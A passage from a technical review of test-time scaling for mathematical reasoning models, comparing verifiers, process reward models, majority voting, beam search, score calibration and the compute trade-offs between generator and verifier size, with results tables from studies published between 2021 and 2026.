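*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows how a verifier can cause regressions. On problems where correct solutions were not in the minority, majority voting scored 99.7% on GSM8K and 99.1% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Best-of-n with the verifier scored 92.7% and 99.5% on the same problems, a loss of 7 points on GSM8K. Over all the GSM8K problems in the comparison, the verifier still led by 76.5% to 75.4%, so its advantage there came entirely from problems where correct solutions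 were in the minority.

Published results allow the same subtraction for real generators. In the next table, the Qwen3-235B figures come from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) and the DeepSeek-R1 figures from *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The three-model row is Ma and Zhang's average for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B on 150 problems from five recent contests, including AIME 2026.

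| Generator | Problems | Samples | Majority voting | Coverage | Room for gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2024 | 12 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | OlympiadBench | 12 | 65.4% | 79.1% | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 16 | 76.7% | 90.0% | 13.3 |
| Three reasoning models | Five contests | 16 | 78.4% | 87.7% | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 16 | 83.3% | 93.3% | 10.0 |
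| Qwen3-235B | MATH-500 | 12 | 95.2% | 98.6% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | GSM8K | 12 | 96.7% | 97.9% | 1.2 |

A verifier has less room to improve on majority voting as majority voting gets more accurate, whether because the generator is stronger or the problems are easier. The table omits QwQ-32B, which Feng and colleagues also tested, because their coverage for it on AIME 2025 with eight samples (73.3%) is below its majority-voting accuracy (76.7%), which is impossible if both figures come from the same samples. Qwen3-235B's low AIME scores are surprising, since much smaller models score above 80% with majority voting on AIME 2025 in other studies. Liu probably ran it without long reasoning or with a tight limit on output length.

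Drawing more samples gives a verifier more room to improve on majority voting, but doesn't make that improvement easier to achieve. DeepSeek-R1's majority-voting accuracy on AIME 2025 was the same with 8 samples as with 64, while coverage rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. The gap between the two grew from three problems to five, but a right answer that first appears after dozens of samples is usually rare, so it has few votes for a verifier's scores to boost.

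### How consistent the remaining errors are

Problems with the same room for improvement over majority voting can differ in how hard that improvement is for a verifier to achieve. If a wrong answer has 30% of the votes and the right one 20%, weighted voting needs the right solutions to score more than 1.5 times as high on average as the wrong ones. If the split is 80% to 5%, they must score more than 16 times as high, which few verifiers will manage. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that more samples would only make the wrong majority more certain.

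A common explanation for the difficulty is that strong generators repeat the same persuasive mistakes. Liu's measurements partly support this. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model and 0.47 for models from different developers, though some of that correlation arises because hard problems are hard on every attempt. As an example of how persuasive the mistakes can be, Feng and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to judge its own 64 solutions to one Chinese olympiad problem, and it approved 55, although only three were right.

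Ma and Zhang's results suggest that consistent mistakes explain only some of majority voting's failures. When the majority vote over 16 samples was wrong, they drew eight more samples from the same model. In 31% of these cases, at least five of the eight repeated the wrong answer. In 60%, no answer received five votes. Many wrong majorities were therefore narrow leads among scattered answers. These are the easiest votes for a verifier to overturn, provided at least one sample is correct.

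When the majority answer was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval, 32% to 56%). Even a perfect verifier choosing among those samples would have left more than half of these errors in place.

### Scoring against written critiques at equal compute

Montgomery and colleagues also compared their small verifier with Heimdall, a 32B model that writes out its reasoning before it judges a solution. Scoring 32 solutions with the small verifier took 2% of the compute needed to generate them, while checking each once with Heimdall took over 50% more compute than generating them. When Heimdall checked each solution twice, the small verifier gave higher accuracy for the same total compute up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, roughly enough to generate 34 solutions and score them with the small verifier. Above that level, Heimdall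 gave higher accuracy.

The study's largest reported lead, 15.3 points on AIME 2025 at 13.8 minutes per problem, overstates the small verifier's advantage. According to the team's timings, the small verifier's system had time for 16 solutions in 13.8 minutes, but Heimdall's had time for only one or two, and a verifier can't help when there is only one solution to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall's system had time for four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

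### Mixed results with newer generators

Feng and colleagues report the clearest negative result. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of the Qwen team's PRMs, to choose among 8 to 64 solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a Chinese olympiad. Across the 24 combinations of generator, benchmark and sample budget, best-of-n selection with the PRM beat majority voting twice, lost five times and tied 17 times. With 64 samples, the two methods had identical accuracy in all six cases, although coverage was 6 to 17 points higher than this accuracy.

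This is good evidence that the PRM added nothing through best-of-n, but Feng and colleagues did not use its scores to weight votes, which can change the result. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), two versions of a PRM lost to majority voting when they picked single solutions but beat it when their scores weighted the votes. The Qwen PRM also learned from an earlier generation of models, which wrote much shorter solutions than QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

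Liu tested four trained verifiers on the same 12 Qwen3-235B solutions to each problem. The verifiers were the two Qwen PRMs; AceMath-72B-RM, which is an ORM; and ThinkPRM-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it scores.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
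| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% |

With the same generator and verifiers, the benefit of using a verifier varies greatly between benchmarks. On AIME 2024, where there were 20 points of room for improvement over majority voting, AceMath-72B-RM selected a correct answer for every problem that had one. On MATH-500, where there were 3.4 points of room, it beat majority voting by only two problems out of 500, and the other three verifiers did worse than majority voting. On AIME 2025, there were 10 points of room, but no verifier gained more than one problem, so a large gain requires room for improvement but isn't guaranteed by it.

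The favourable results come mostly from verifiers trained for the generator they score. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network to score each reasoning step from the generator's internal activations. They trained it on 10,000 of the same generator's solutions to older problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), labelling each step by whether the solution's final answer was correct. At test time, the system starts 64 solutions, abandons the lowest-scoring one whenever the processor's memory fills up, and takes a weighted vote among the rest.

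On the 2024 and 2025 HMMT problems, this method beat majority voting by 6.3 points with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 3.4 points with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and 1.2 points with the 14B Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Majority voting scored 57.9%, 62.9% and 65.9% with these generators, so the gain shrank as the baseline rose. But three models from different families are weak evidence for a trend, and on AIME 2025 the gains were all between 0.8 and 1.7 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of abandoning solutions and weighting the votes.

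Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, built the verifier into the generator. A special token activates a small set of added parameters, which use the generator's already computed internal state to estimate whether the solution so far is correct. The training target starts at 0.5 and moves linearly to 1 for a correct solution or 0 for an incorrect one, so training needs only final answers as labels. They report that the method consistently outperformed earlier verifiers, among which they count majority voting, with generators of 4B, 8B and 32B parameters.

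In *PRISM* (2026), a PRM both guides a 20B model's search for solutions and weights the final vote. On AIME 2025, the system scored 90.0% with the PRM-weighted vote and 87.8% with a plain vote over the same solutions, a difference of less than one problem. On GPQA, the plain vote was slightly better, at 71.7% against 71.4%. Ordinary majority voting without the guided search scored 76.7% on AIME 2025, so 11.1 of the 13.3 points gained there came before the final vote.

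Verifiers still help more clearly with generators that do not use long reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) compares verifier-weighted voting with majority voting on MATH-500, using a compressed 7B Qwen2.5 model that solved 71.0% of the problems with one greedy answer. Weighted voting scored higher at every sample count tested, up to eight. With two samples, it scored 72.7% and majority voting 70.0%, partly because a majority vote ties when the two answers differ. Ties probably also explain some of the lead that Montgomery and colleagues found at very small sample budgets.

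Switching to a better generator can also raise accuracy more than adding a verifier. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, majority voting over 16 samples scored 69.6% with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, while eight samples from Qwen3-30B scored 84.0%. This 14-point difference is larger than the 8B model would typically gain from any verifier described here. Ma and Zhang also tried letting Qwen3-30B overrule the 8B model's vote whenever enough of its eight answers agreed. At every agreement threshold, the combination scored lower than a simple vote among those eight answers.

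## Step-by-step search with a process reward model as the generator grows

In most experiments so far, the verifier scored finished solutions. A PRM can also score unfinished ones, so a search can abandon a bad attempt early and use the saved compute on a better one. In studies from 2024 and 2025, this search helped weak generators most. With a 72B generator, ranking finished solutions worked better. The results also depended heavily on which PRM scored the steps.

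### How beam search uses a PRM

With a sample budget of 16, beam search can work like this:

1. The generator writes 16 different first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The generator writes four different next steps for each of those, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, then picks one of the 16 final answers, for example by weighted voting.

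The beam width is the number of partial solutions kept after each round, and the branching factor is the number of continuations generated from each one. Both are four here. Some papers use "beam width" to mean the branching factor.

If solutions have eight steps, best-of-16 generates 128 steps in total. Beam search generates 16 steps in each of eight rounds, also 128, so researchers usually treat the two as having equal budgets. The budgets are only approximately equal, because a PRM can steer the search towards longer or shorter solutions.

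Pruning can greatly increase the chance of finding a correct solution. Suppose each of the eight steps has a 50% chance of being correct if the earlier ones are. A single solution then has a 0.4% chance of being correct, and 16 independent solutions have only a 6% chance of including a correct one. With a perfect PRM, beam search almost always succeeds, because about half of the 16 new steps in each round are correct and the search needs only four correct ones.

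A real PRM makes mistakes, and beam search cannot return to a partial solution it has discarded. If each round has a 5% chance of dropping every sound partial solution, only 66% of searches still have a sound one after eight rounds. Best-of-n discards nothing until the solutions are complete. Its samples are also independent, whereas the 16 solutions at the end of a beam search may all share the same first few steps, which weakens the final vote.

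### Beam search with PaLM 2 in 2024

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on MATH-500 using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained their PRM on Monte Carlo step labels from the same generator and chose the final answer for both methods by weighted voting.

Beam search was much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often fell behind. To find out why, Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts:

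- On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not.
- On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better.
- On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

The drop on easy problems happens because the search over-optimises the PRM. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, a more thorough method, generated up to three further steps before scoring each candidate. It generally did worse than the other methods at equal budgets, partly because the extra steps used up the budget.

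*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar reversal with DeepSeekMath and Mistral generators. PRM-guided search was more than 20% ahead of repeated sampling at a sample size of one, but it improved more slowly as the sample size grew and eventually fell behind. The decline was worse on harder problems, which does not fit the explanation that over-optimisation mainly affects easy ones.

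Since neither method was best everywhere, Snell and colleagues chose the better one for each difficulty group and budget, using half of the test problems to choose and the other half to measure accuracy. With 16 samples per problem, this nearly matched best-of-n with 64. This fourfold reduction assumes that each problem's difficulty is already known, because it leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. A second version estimated difficulty from average PRM scores instead of known answers. It needed just as many samples and lost some of its advantage at larger budgets.

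### Generators from 0.5B to 72B

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, repeated the comparison with many more models. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generators, seven PRMs of 1.5B to 72B parameters, and budgets of up to 256 in most experiments. They also tested diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which splits the budget into separate beam searches. With a budget of 16 and a branching factor of four, DVTS runs four searches that each keep only their best candidate, so one overrated partial solution can take up no more than a quarter of the budget.

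Liu and colleagues called a problem easy for a generator that solved it in at least half of its attempts, and hard for one that solved it in less than a tenth. The best method on MATH-500 was:

| Generator size | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7B | Best-of-n | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-n | Best-of-n | Best-of-n |

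They explain this by saying that larger models reason well enough not to need help with each step. The result can't be due only to more of the problems being easy for a larger generator, because the table defines difficulty separately for each generator, and best-of-n was still the best method on the problems that were hard for the 72B model. There were few of those, however, since the 72B model solved 76% of the benchmark's problems more than 80% of the time.

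The best method also helped less as the generator grew. In the next table, "best method" means the most accurate combination that Liu and colleagues report for each Qwen2.5 generator on MATH-500. The last column shows the share of majority voting's errors that this method removed.

| Generator | One answer | Majority voting | Best method | Lead over voting (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
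| 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 29.2 | 55% |
| 1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 17.2 | 54% |
| 3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 10.6 | 46% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 14B | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% | 5.4 | 38% |
| 32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 3.6 | 28% |
| 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 4.6 | 36% |

The lead falls from 29 points to about 4. Some of this drop is inevitable because a stronger generator leaves fewer errors to correct, but the share of errors removed also falls. The best method scored about 91% with every generator of 7B or larger, so the remaining errors may reflect the PRM's limits more than the generator's. The generators date from 2024 and are well behind current models.

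*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a single strong pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the 7B PRM its developers had built for it, on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the better of two beam searches 71.9%, and majority voting 71.4%. Beam search was not significantly worse than best-of-8, but it generated considerably more text. Coverage was 79.8%, so the PRM failed to pick out some correct solutions.

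Cinquin and colleagues trace the problem to the scores of early steps. The PRM's score correlated with whether the answer was right at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect PRM would show some decline, because the outcome is still open at earlier steps, but beam search has to rely on these early scores and best-of-n does not. Generating 20 candidates per step instead of 6 and keeping only the best didn't improve accuracy, which was 71.2% compared with 71.6%.

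*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows mathematically why more candidates can worsen the search when scores are noisy. Suppose a PRM scores the one promising candidate above any particular dead end 92% of the time. With normally distributed noise, some dead end still scores highest in about 40% of rounds if there are 15 dead ends, and in 62% if there are 63. The paper proposes keeping candidates that score well but also differ from one another. This improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings, without retraining the PRM.

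### Scoring a generator that the PRM has not seen

Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but it worked badly with PaLM 2. Even best-of-n easily found wrong solutions that the PRM rated highly. They suspect that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K, so they made their own labels.

Liu and colleagues found large differences between PRMs on MATH-500. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, searches guided by the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs kept improving with larger compute budgets. Searches guided by Math-Shepherd and two RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting. With these weaker PRMs, best-of-n was usually better than search, probably because it uses the PRM only once.

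Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to PRMs scoring solutions unlike those in their training data. But none of the seven PRMs had trained on solutions by Llama 3.1, and some guided it well. The two RLHFlow PRMs were built from Llama-3.1-8B, but their training solutions came from other models. A mismatch between generator and training data therefore doesn't always make a PRM fail, and the quality of its labels and base model seems to matter as well.

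Across the PRMs, accuracy after search rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the PRM's score for finding wrong steps. In the Qwen team's best-of-8 tests, the ability to find errors had made almost no difference. It may matter more in search, where the PRM has to judge steps before any answer exists, but seven PRMs that differ in many ways are too little evidence to establish this.

A PRM can also carry biases from its training data into the search, such as a bias toward longer solutions. One RLHFlow PRM was trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens and the other on solutions averaging 237. With the same generator and sample budget, searches guided by the first used nearly twice as many tokens, and therefore more compute.

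In one published example, the task was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The PRM trained on short solutions scored a faulty step 0.87 and led the search to 660, which contains a 6. The other PRM led the search to the right answer, 2,220, using 2,419 tokens compared with 890 for the first search. In another example, a solution confused two sides of a right triangle, and the PRM scored that step 0.90 and the resulting wrong answer 0.99. Liu and colleagues also found such errors on MATH problems, even though the PRMs were trained on MATH.

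### Whether a 1B model beat a 405B model

The title's claim rests on a comparison between small Llama models with search and Llama-3.1-405B giving one answer per problem:

| System | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B with search | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B with search, n = 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with search | 75.6% | 30.0% |

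The 1B model solved four more of the 500 MATH-500 problems than the 405B model, but only after its budget was raised to 512. On AIME, it solved three problems and the 405B model solved seven. The 3B model beat the 405B model on both benchmarks, solving 21 more problems on MATH-500 and two more on AIME.

The two sides of the comparison did not use equal compute. Writing 512 solutions with a 1B model takes about 1.3 times as much compute as writing one solution of the same length with a 405B model. Having a 7B PRM read every solution raises this to about 10 times, and a 72B PRM raises it to about 92 times. Liu and colleagues do not name the PRM behind the 1B result. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 91.0% in the earlier table came from a 72B PRM, which is about ten times the size of the generator, while a 7B PRM gave 88.0%.

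They report that the 3B model used 28% less test-time compute than the 405B model, but they don't list the PRM's compute separately. If the test-time figure excludes it, adding a 7B PRM would bring the 3B system to about 2.4 times the 405B model's test-time compute. They also report that total compute was lower by a factor of about 225, but nearly all of that compute went to pre-training the generators.

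The 405B model was also tested without majority voting, which raised Llama-3.1-8B from 49.8% to 66.4% on the same benchmark. Voting over even a few answers would probably have put the 405B model ahead of the 1B system. Liu and colleagues also don't describe choosing their methods on one half of the problems and testing them on the other, as Snell and colleagues did, which could slightly favour the systems that used search.

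The abstract also claims that a 7B model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both benchmarks, but on MATH-500 it scored 95.2%, above o1's 94.8% and below R1's 97.3%. On AIME it led both by about one problem. This 7B model was trained on 800,000 solutions selected from R1's output, so a fair account of its training compute would include some of R1's. On hard problems, that training also improved results more than search did. With a single answer, the 7B model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-7B with search and a 72B PRM scored 36.7%.

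Snell and colleagues had made a more careful comparison, between PaLM 2 with search and a model about 14 times as large that gave one answer. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use

$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}(M-1)$$

times its normal compute per problem for the same total, where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the number of tokens in pre-training and $D_{\text{use}}$ the number generated over the model's lifetime. With M = 14, this comes to 258 times the normal compute if the model generates 0.16 tokens for every training token, but only 16 times if it generates 22. The smaller model with search was better on easy and medium problems or when it had to answer few questions. The larger model was better on hard problems and under heavy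 use. This calculation leaves out the PRM as well.

### Checking every few steps

Beam search calls the PRM after every step, which is usually a paragraph. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether that is too often. They found that more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range.

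Their method adds an interval g to beam search. After each check, the search extends every surviving solution by g − 1 steps without branching, then writes several versions of the next step for the PRM to compare. With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search. If $B_1$ solutions survive each check and each gets $B_2$ continuations, the generator writes on average

$$\frac{B_1(g-1+B_2)}{g}$$

steps for every step of progress. With 16 survivors and four continuations, that is 64 steps for g = 1, 40 for g = 2 and 32 for g = 3. Checking every third step therefore halves the writing as well as reducing the number of PRM calls.

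The best interval between PRM checks depended on the generator. With a 1.5B PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best on MATH-500 with checks every two to four steps at medium and high budgets. With a check every three steps (g = 3), it reached about 88%, while ordinary beam search needed four times as much compute to reach 87.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker generator with no special training in mathematics, did best with a check after every step. Both used the same PRM, so the difference comes from the generators' training as well as their size. At the lowest budgets, frequent checks were safer even for the stronger generator.

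Harder MATH problems needed more frequent checks. AIME is harder still, but all the generators tended to do better on it with fewer checks at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that a broader search helps on AIME or that the PRM's step scores are less reliable there. The second explanation would fit the lower correlations that Cinquin and colleagues found outside GSM8K and MATH.

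With the interval chosen on 250 separate problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 90.1% at n = 64, compared with 87.0% using beam search, 87.6% using best-of-n and 89.2% using DVTS. This took about half the compute of each of those methods. The lead over DVTS is only four or five problems, and choosing the interval relied on MATH's human difficulty ratings, which a new problem would not have. The compute estimate also treats each PRM call as if the PRM read a single token, which understates the compute used for checking in every method.

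### Reading PRM scores as probabilities

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores from the Qwen team's 7B PRM match the chance that a partial solution reaches the right answer. If they do, partial solutions scored 0.9 should succeed about 90% of the time. The study had six generators complete partial solutions many times and compared the scores with the actual success rates. The calibration error in the next table is the average gap between the two, after grouping partial solutions with similar scores. An error of 0.28 means that the scores were off by 28 percentage points on average.

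| Generator | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, corrected | AIME 2024–25, original | AIME 2024–25, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

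Most of the errors were overestimates. A PRM can't be accurate for every generator at once, because its score depends on the partial solution but not on which model will finish it. If a 1B model would reach the right answer from a given partial solution 30% of the time and a 7B model 80% of the time, no single score is right for both.

On MATH-500, the overconfidence is worst for weak generators, as Park and colleagues describe, but on AIME the largest errors occur with the two models trained on R1's long solutions. Those models did unusually badly in this study. The Qwen version scored 14% on AIME with one sample, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 63% for the same model on the 2024 exam. The set-up may have cut long solutions short, which would make a promising partial solution fail for reasons the PRM couldn't detect.

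Overconfidence does no harm when a PRM only ranks solutions, since lowering all the scores in the same way leaves the order unchanged. It matters when the scores decide how many samples to draw. If one sample is right with probability p, the number needed to include a right answer with probability C is

$$n=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For C = 0.99, this is 2 samples when p = 0.9, 7 when p = 0.5 and 44 when p = 0.1. If the PRM reports 0.9 and the truth is 0.1, the system draws 2 samples and has only a 19% chance of including a right answer.

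To correct the scores, Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's output layer separately for each generator, using 500 MATH training problems. The new layer predicts a range for p, and they used a value near the bottom of that range to avoid drawing too few samples. On MATH-500, with a maximum of 64 samples per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 23% of the budget on average and scored 83.7%, compared with 85.4% for the full budget. Llama-3.2-1B used 64% and scored 46.2%, compared with 47.6%. The original scores were so optimistic that the system drew about one sample per problem and gained nothing. On AIME, every generator used over 90% of the budget with the corrected scores, so the method saved few samples.

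The same experiments compare beam search with best-of-n for all six generators, using one PRM and a budget of 64. The last two columns show results for a beam search that uses corrected scores to set how many continuations to generate.

| Generator, on MATH-500 | Best-of-64 | Beam search | Adaptive beam search | Share of beam search's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 99% |
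| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.4% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 58% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 82.4% | 70.2% | 85.4% | 40% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 82.8% | 87.4% | 37% |

Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger generator gained less from beam search. With the two R1-distilled models, beam search scored lower than best-of-n, by 12 points in one case. The adaptive version recovered the loss with less searching. When it generates only one continuation for each of its eight partial solutions, it discards nothing and works like best-of-8, so repeated pruning probably caused the loss.

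Their low single-sample scores make this weak evidence about long-reasoning models in general, and guided search did help the 20B model in *PRISM*.

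## How large the verifier should be relative to the generator

A larger verifier usually judges solutions more accurately, but it has to read every sample, so it can use more compute than the generator. Liu, Gao and colleagues, for example, got their best result with a 7B generator by using a 72B PRM. Experiments that vary the sizes of both models suggest that a large verifier helps most when the generator is weak. Researchers have also improved verification by combining many weak verifiers or letting a small one run code, instead of using one larger model.

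### The cost of scoring

A model with P parameters needs about 2P operations for each token it reads or writes. If the generator has G parameters, the verifier V, and each solution L tokens, then generating and scoring n solutions takes about

$$2nL(G+V)$$

operations. This is 1 + V/G times the cost of generating them, so the same compute would buy n(1 + V/G) solutions for majority voting. For a 7B generator and 64 samples, the figures are:

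| Verifier | Compute relative to generation alone | Samples for majority voting at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.07 | 69 |
| 1.5B | 1.2 | 78 |
| 7B | 2 | 128 |
| 32B | 5.6 | 357 |
| 72B | 11.3 | about 720 |

At the bottom of this table, majority voting is a weak alternative to a large verifier because it gains little beyond a few hundred samples. A larger generator is a stronger alternative. Total compute depends only on the sum G + V, so the compute used by a 7B generator with a 72B verifier is also enough to generate about 70 solutions with a 72B model. A large verifier is therefore worth using only if judging a small model's solutions works better than having the large model solve the problem.

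By this measure, a slightly better verifier can require much more compute. In the Qwen team's tests, a 72B PRM was 1.7 points better than a 7B one in best-of-8, but with a 7B generator, the larger PRM raises the compute for generating and scoring each sample 5.6-fold. When Montgomery and colleagues paired a 1.5B verifier with a 32B generator, scoring added only 2% to the compute used for generation. It would have added about 5% if the verifier had read everything the generator wrote instead of only the final write-up.

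Scoring takes less time than these operation counts suggest. A generator has to write its tokens one after another, and for each one the processor loads the model's parameters from memory again. A verifier can read all the tokens of a finished solution in parallel, so one load serves the whole text. The difference is smaller when a generator writes many solutions at once, because they can share each load. The verifier still has to fit in memory, and one that writes a critique loses most of the time advantage. If the critique has C tokens, the total compute becomes

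$$1+\frac{V}{G}\left(1+\frac{C}{L}\right)$$

times the cost of generation. A small verifier with a long critique can therefore cost as much as a large one that only gives a score.

### Nine pairings of small models

Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, varied both sizes with trained verifiers. They fine-tuned generators of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on synthetic word problems with solutions written as Python programs. To train the verifiers, they sampled 48 programs for each GSM8K training problem and labelled them by their final answers. As in the 2021 study, the verifiers made a prediction after every token. At test time, each verifier picked one of 48 solutions:

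| Generator | One solution, no verifier | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1% | 68.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| 350M | 65.9% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| 1.3B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 81.5% |

The best pairing of generator and verifier reached 81.5% on GSM8K, above the 77.4% the team measured for GPT-3.5, which had written the training problems. GSM8K no longer challenges strong models, but the comparison between sizes is still informative.

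A 125M generator with a 1.3B verifier scored 76.1%, while the reverse pairing scored 71.7%. Both pairings use the same compute, because G + V and the number of samples are equal. With 1,319 test problems, the difference between two independent scores near 74% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 4.4-point lead is probably real. Across the grid, making the verifier ten times larger raised accuracy by an average of 9.1 points, while making the generator ten times larger raised it by 6.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed total size, giving more of the parameters to the verifier may be more efficient.

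This contradicts the 2021 ablation, in which a large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse. The most likely reason is that the TinyGSM generators differed much less in ability. With one solution per problem, even the smallest solved 63% of the test problems, and the largest scored only 5 points higher. In 2021, the fine-tuned 6B and 175B GPT-3 models were about 14 points apart, so a larger generator gave the verifier many more correct solutions to choose from. When a small generator can produce correct solutions to most problems, picking out the correct ones becomes harder than generating them.

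The two studies also trained their models differently. The TinyGSM generators learned from millions of problems, but the labelled solutions used to train the verifiers covered only about 7,500. A larger verifier may have made up for this lack of variety with what it had learned before verifier training. Neither study varied the amount of training data at each model size, so this explanation is untested.

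The results on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simpler word problems with confusing variations, are less clear. The small generator with the large verifier scored 74.1% and the reverse pairing 72.2%, a difference of about one standard error. The best pairing was a 350M generator with a 1.3B verifier, which scored 79.0%, compared with 75.6% when both models were 1.3B.

Training data mattered about as much as a moderate change in size. Training the 1.3B verifier on solutions from several stages of the generator's training, instead of one, raised accuracy from 78.9% to 81.5%. Increasing the verifier from 350M to 1.3B with the same generator raised accuracy by 3.2 points. Whether the verifier was trained on solutions from the generator it judged mattered less. A 350M verifier trained on a 350M generator's solutions reached 78.1% when it judged the 1.3B generator, close to the 78.3% in the grid.

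### Accepting right solutions and rejecting wrong ones

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) compared many more models but did not train any of them as verifiers. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2B to 72B parameters, each as both a generator and a verifier, for a total of 225 pairings. Their mathematics set has 2,347 problems from eight benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME. They prompted each verifier to explain its judgement of a solution and then label the solution correct or incorrect.

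A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as that of a verifier that guesses at random.

The effect of filtering follows from these rates. If a generator solves a problem with probability p, the share of correct solutions among those that the verifier accepts is approximately

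$$p'=\frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

It is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{1-\text{TNR}}$$

When a solution passes the verifier, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by TPR/(1 − TNR). If most correct solutions already pass, TPR can rise only a little, so further improvement has to come from rejecting more wrong solutions.

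### Errors that are harder to detect

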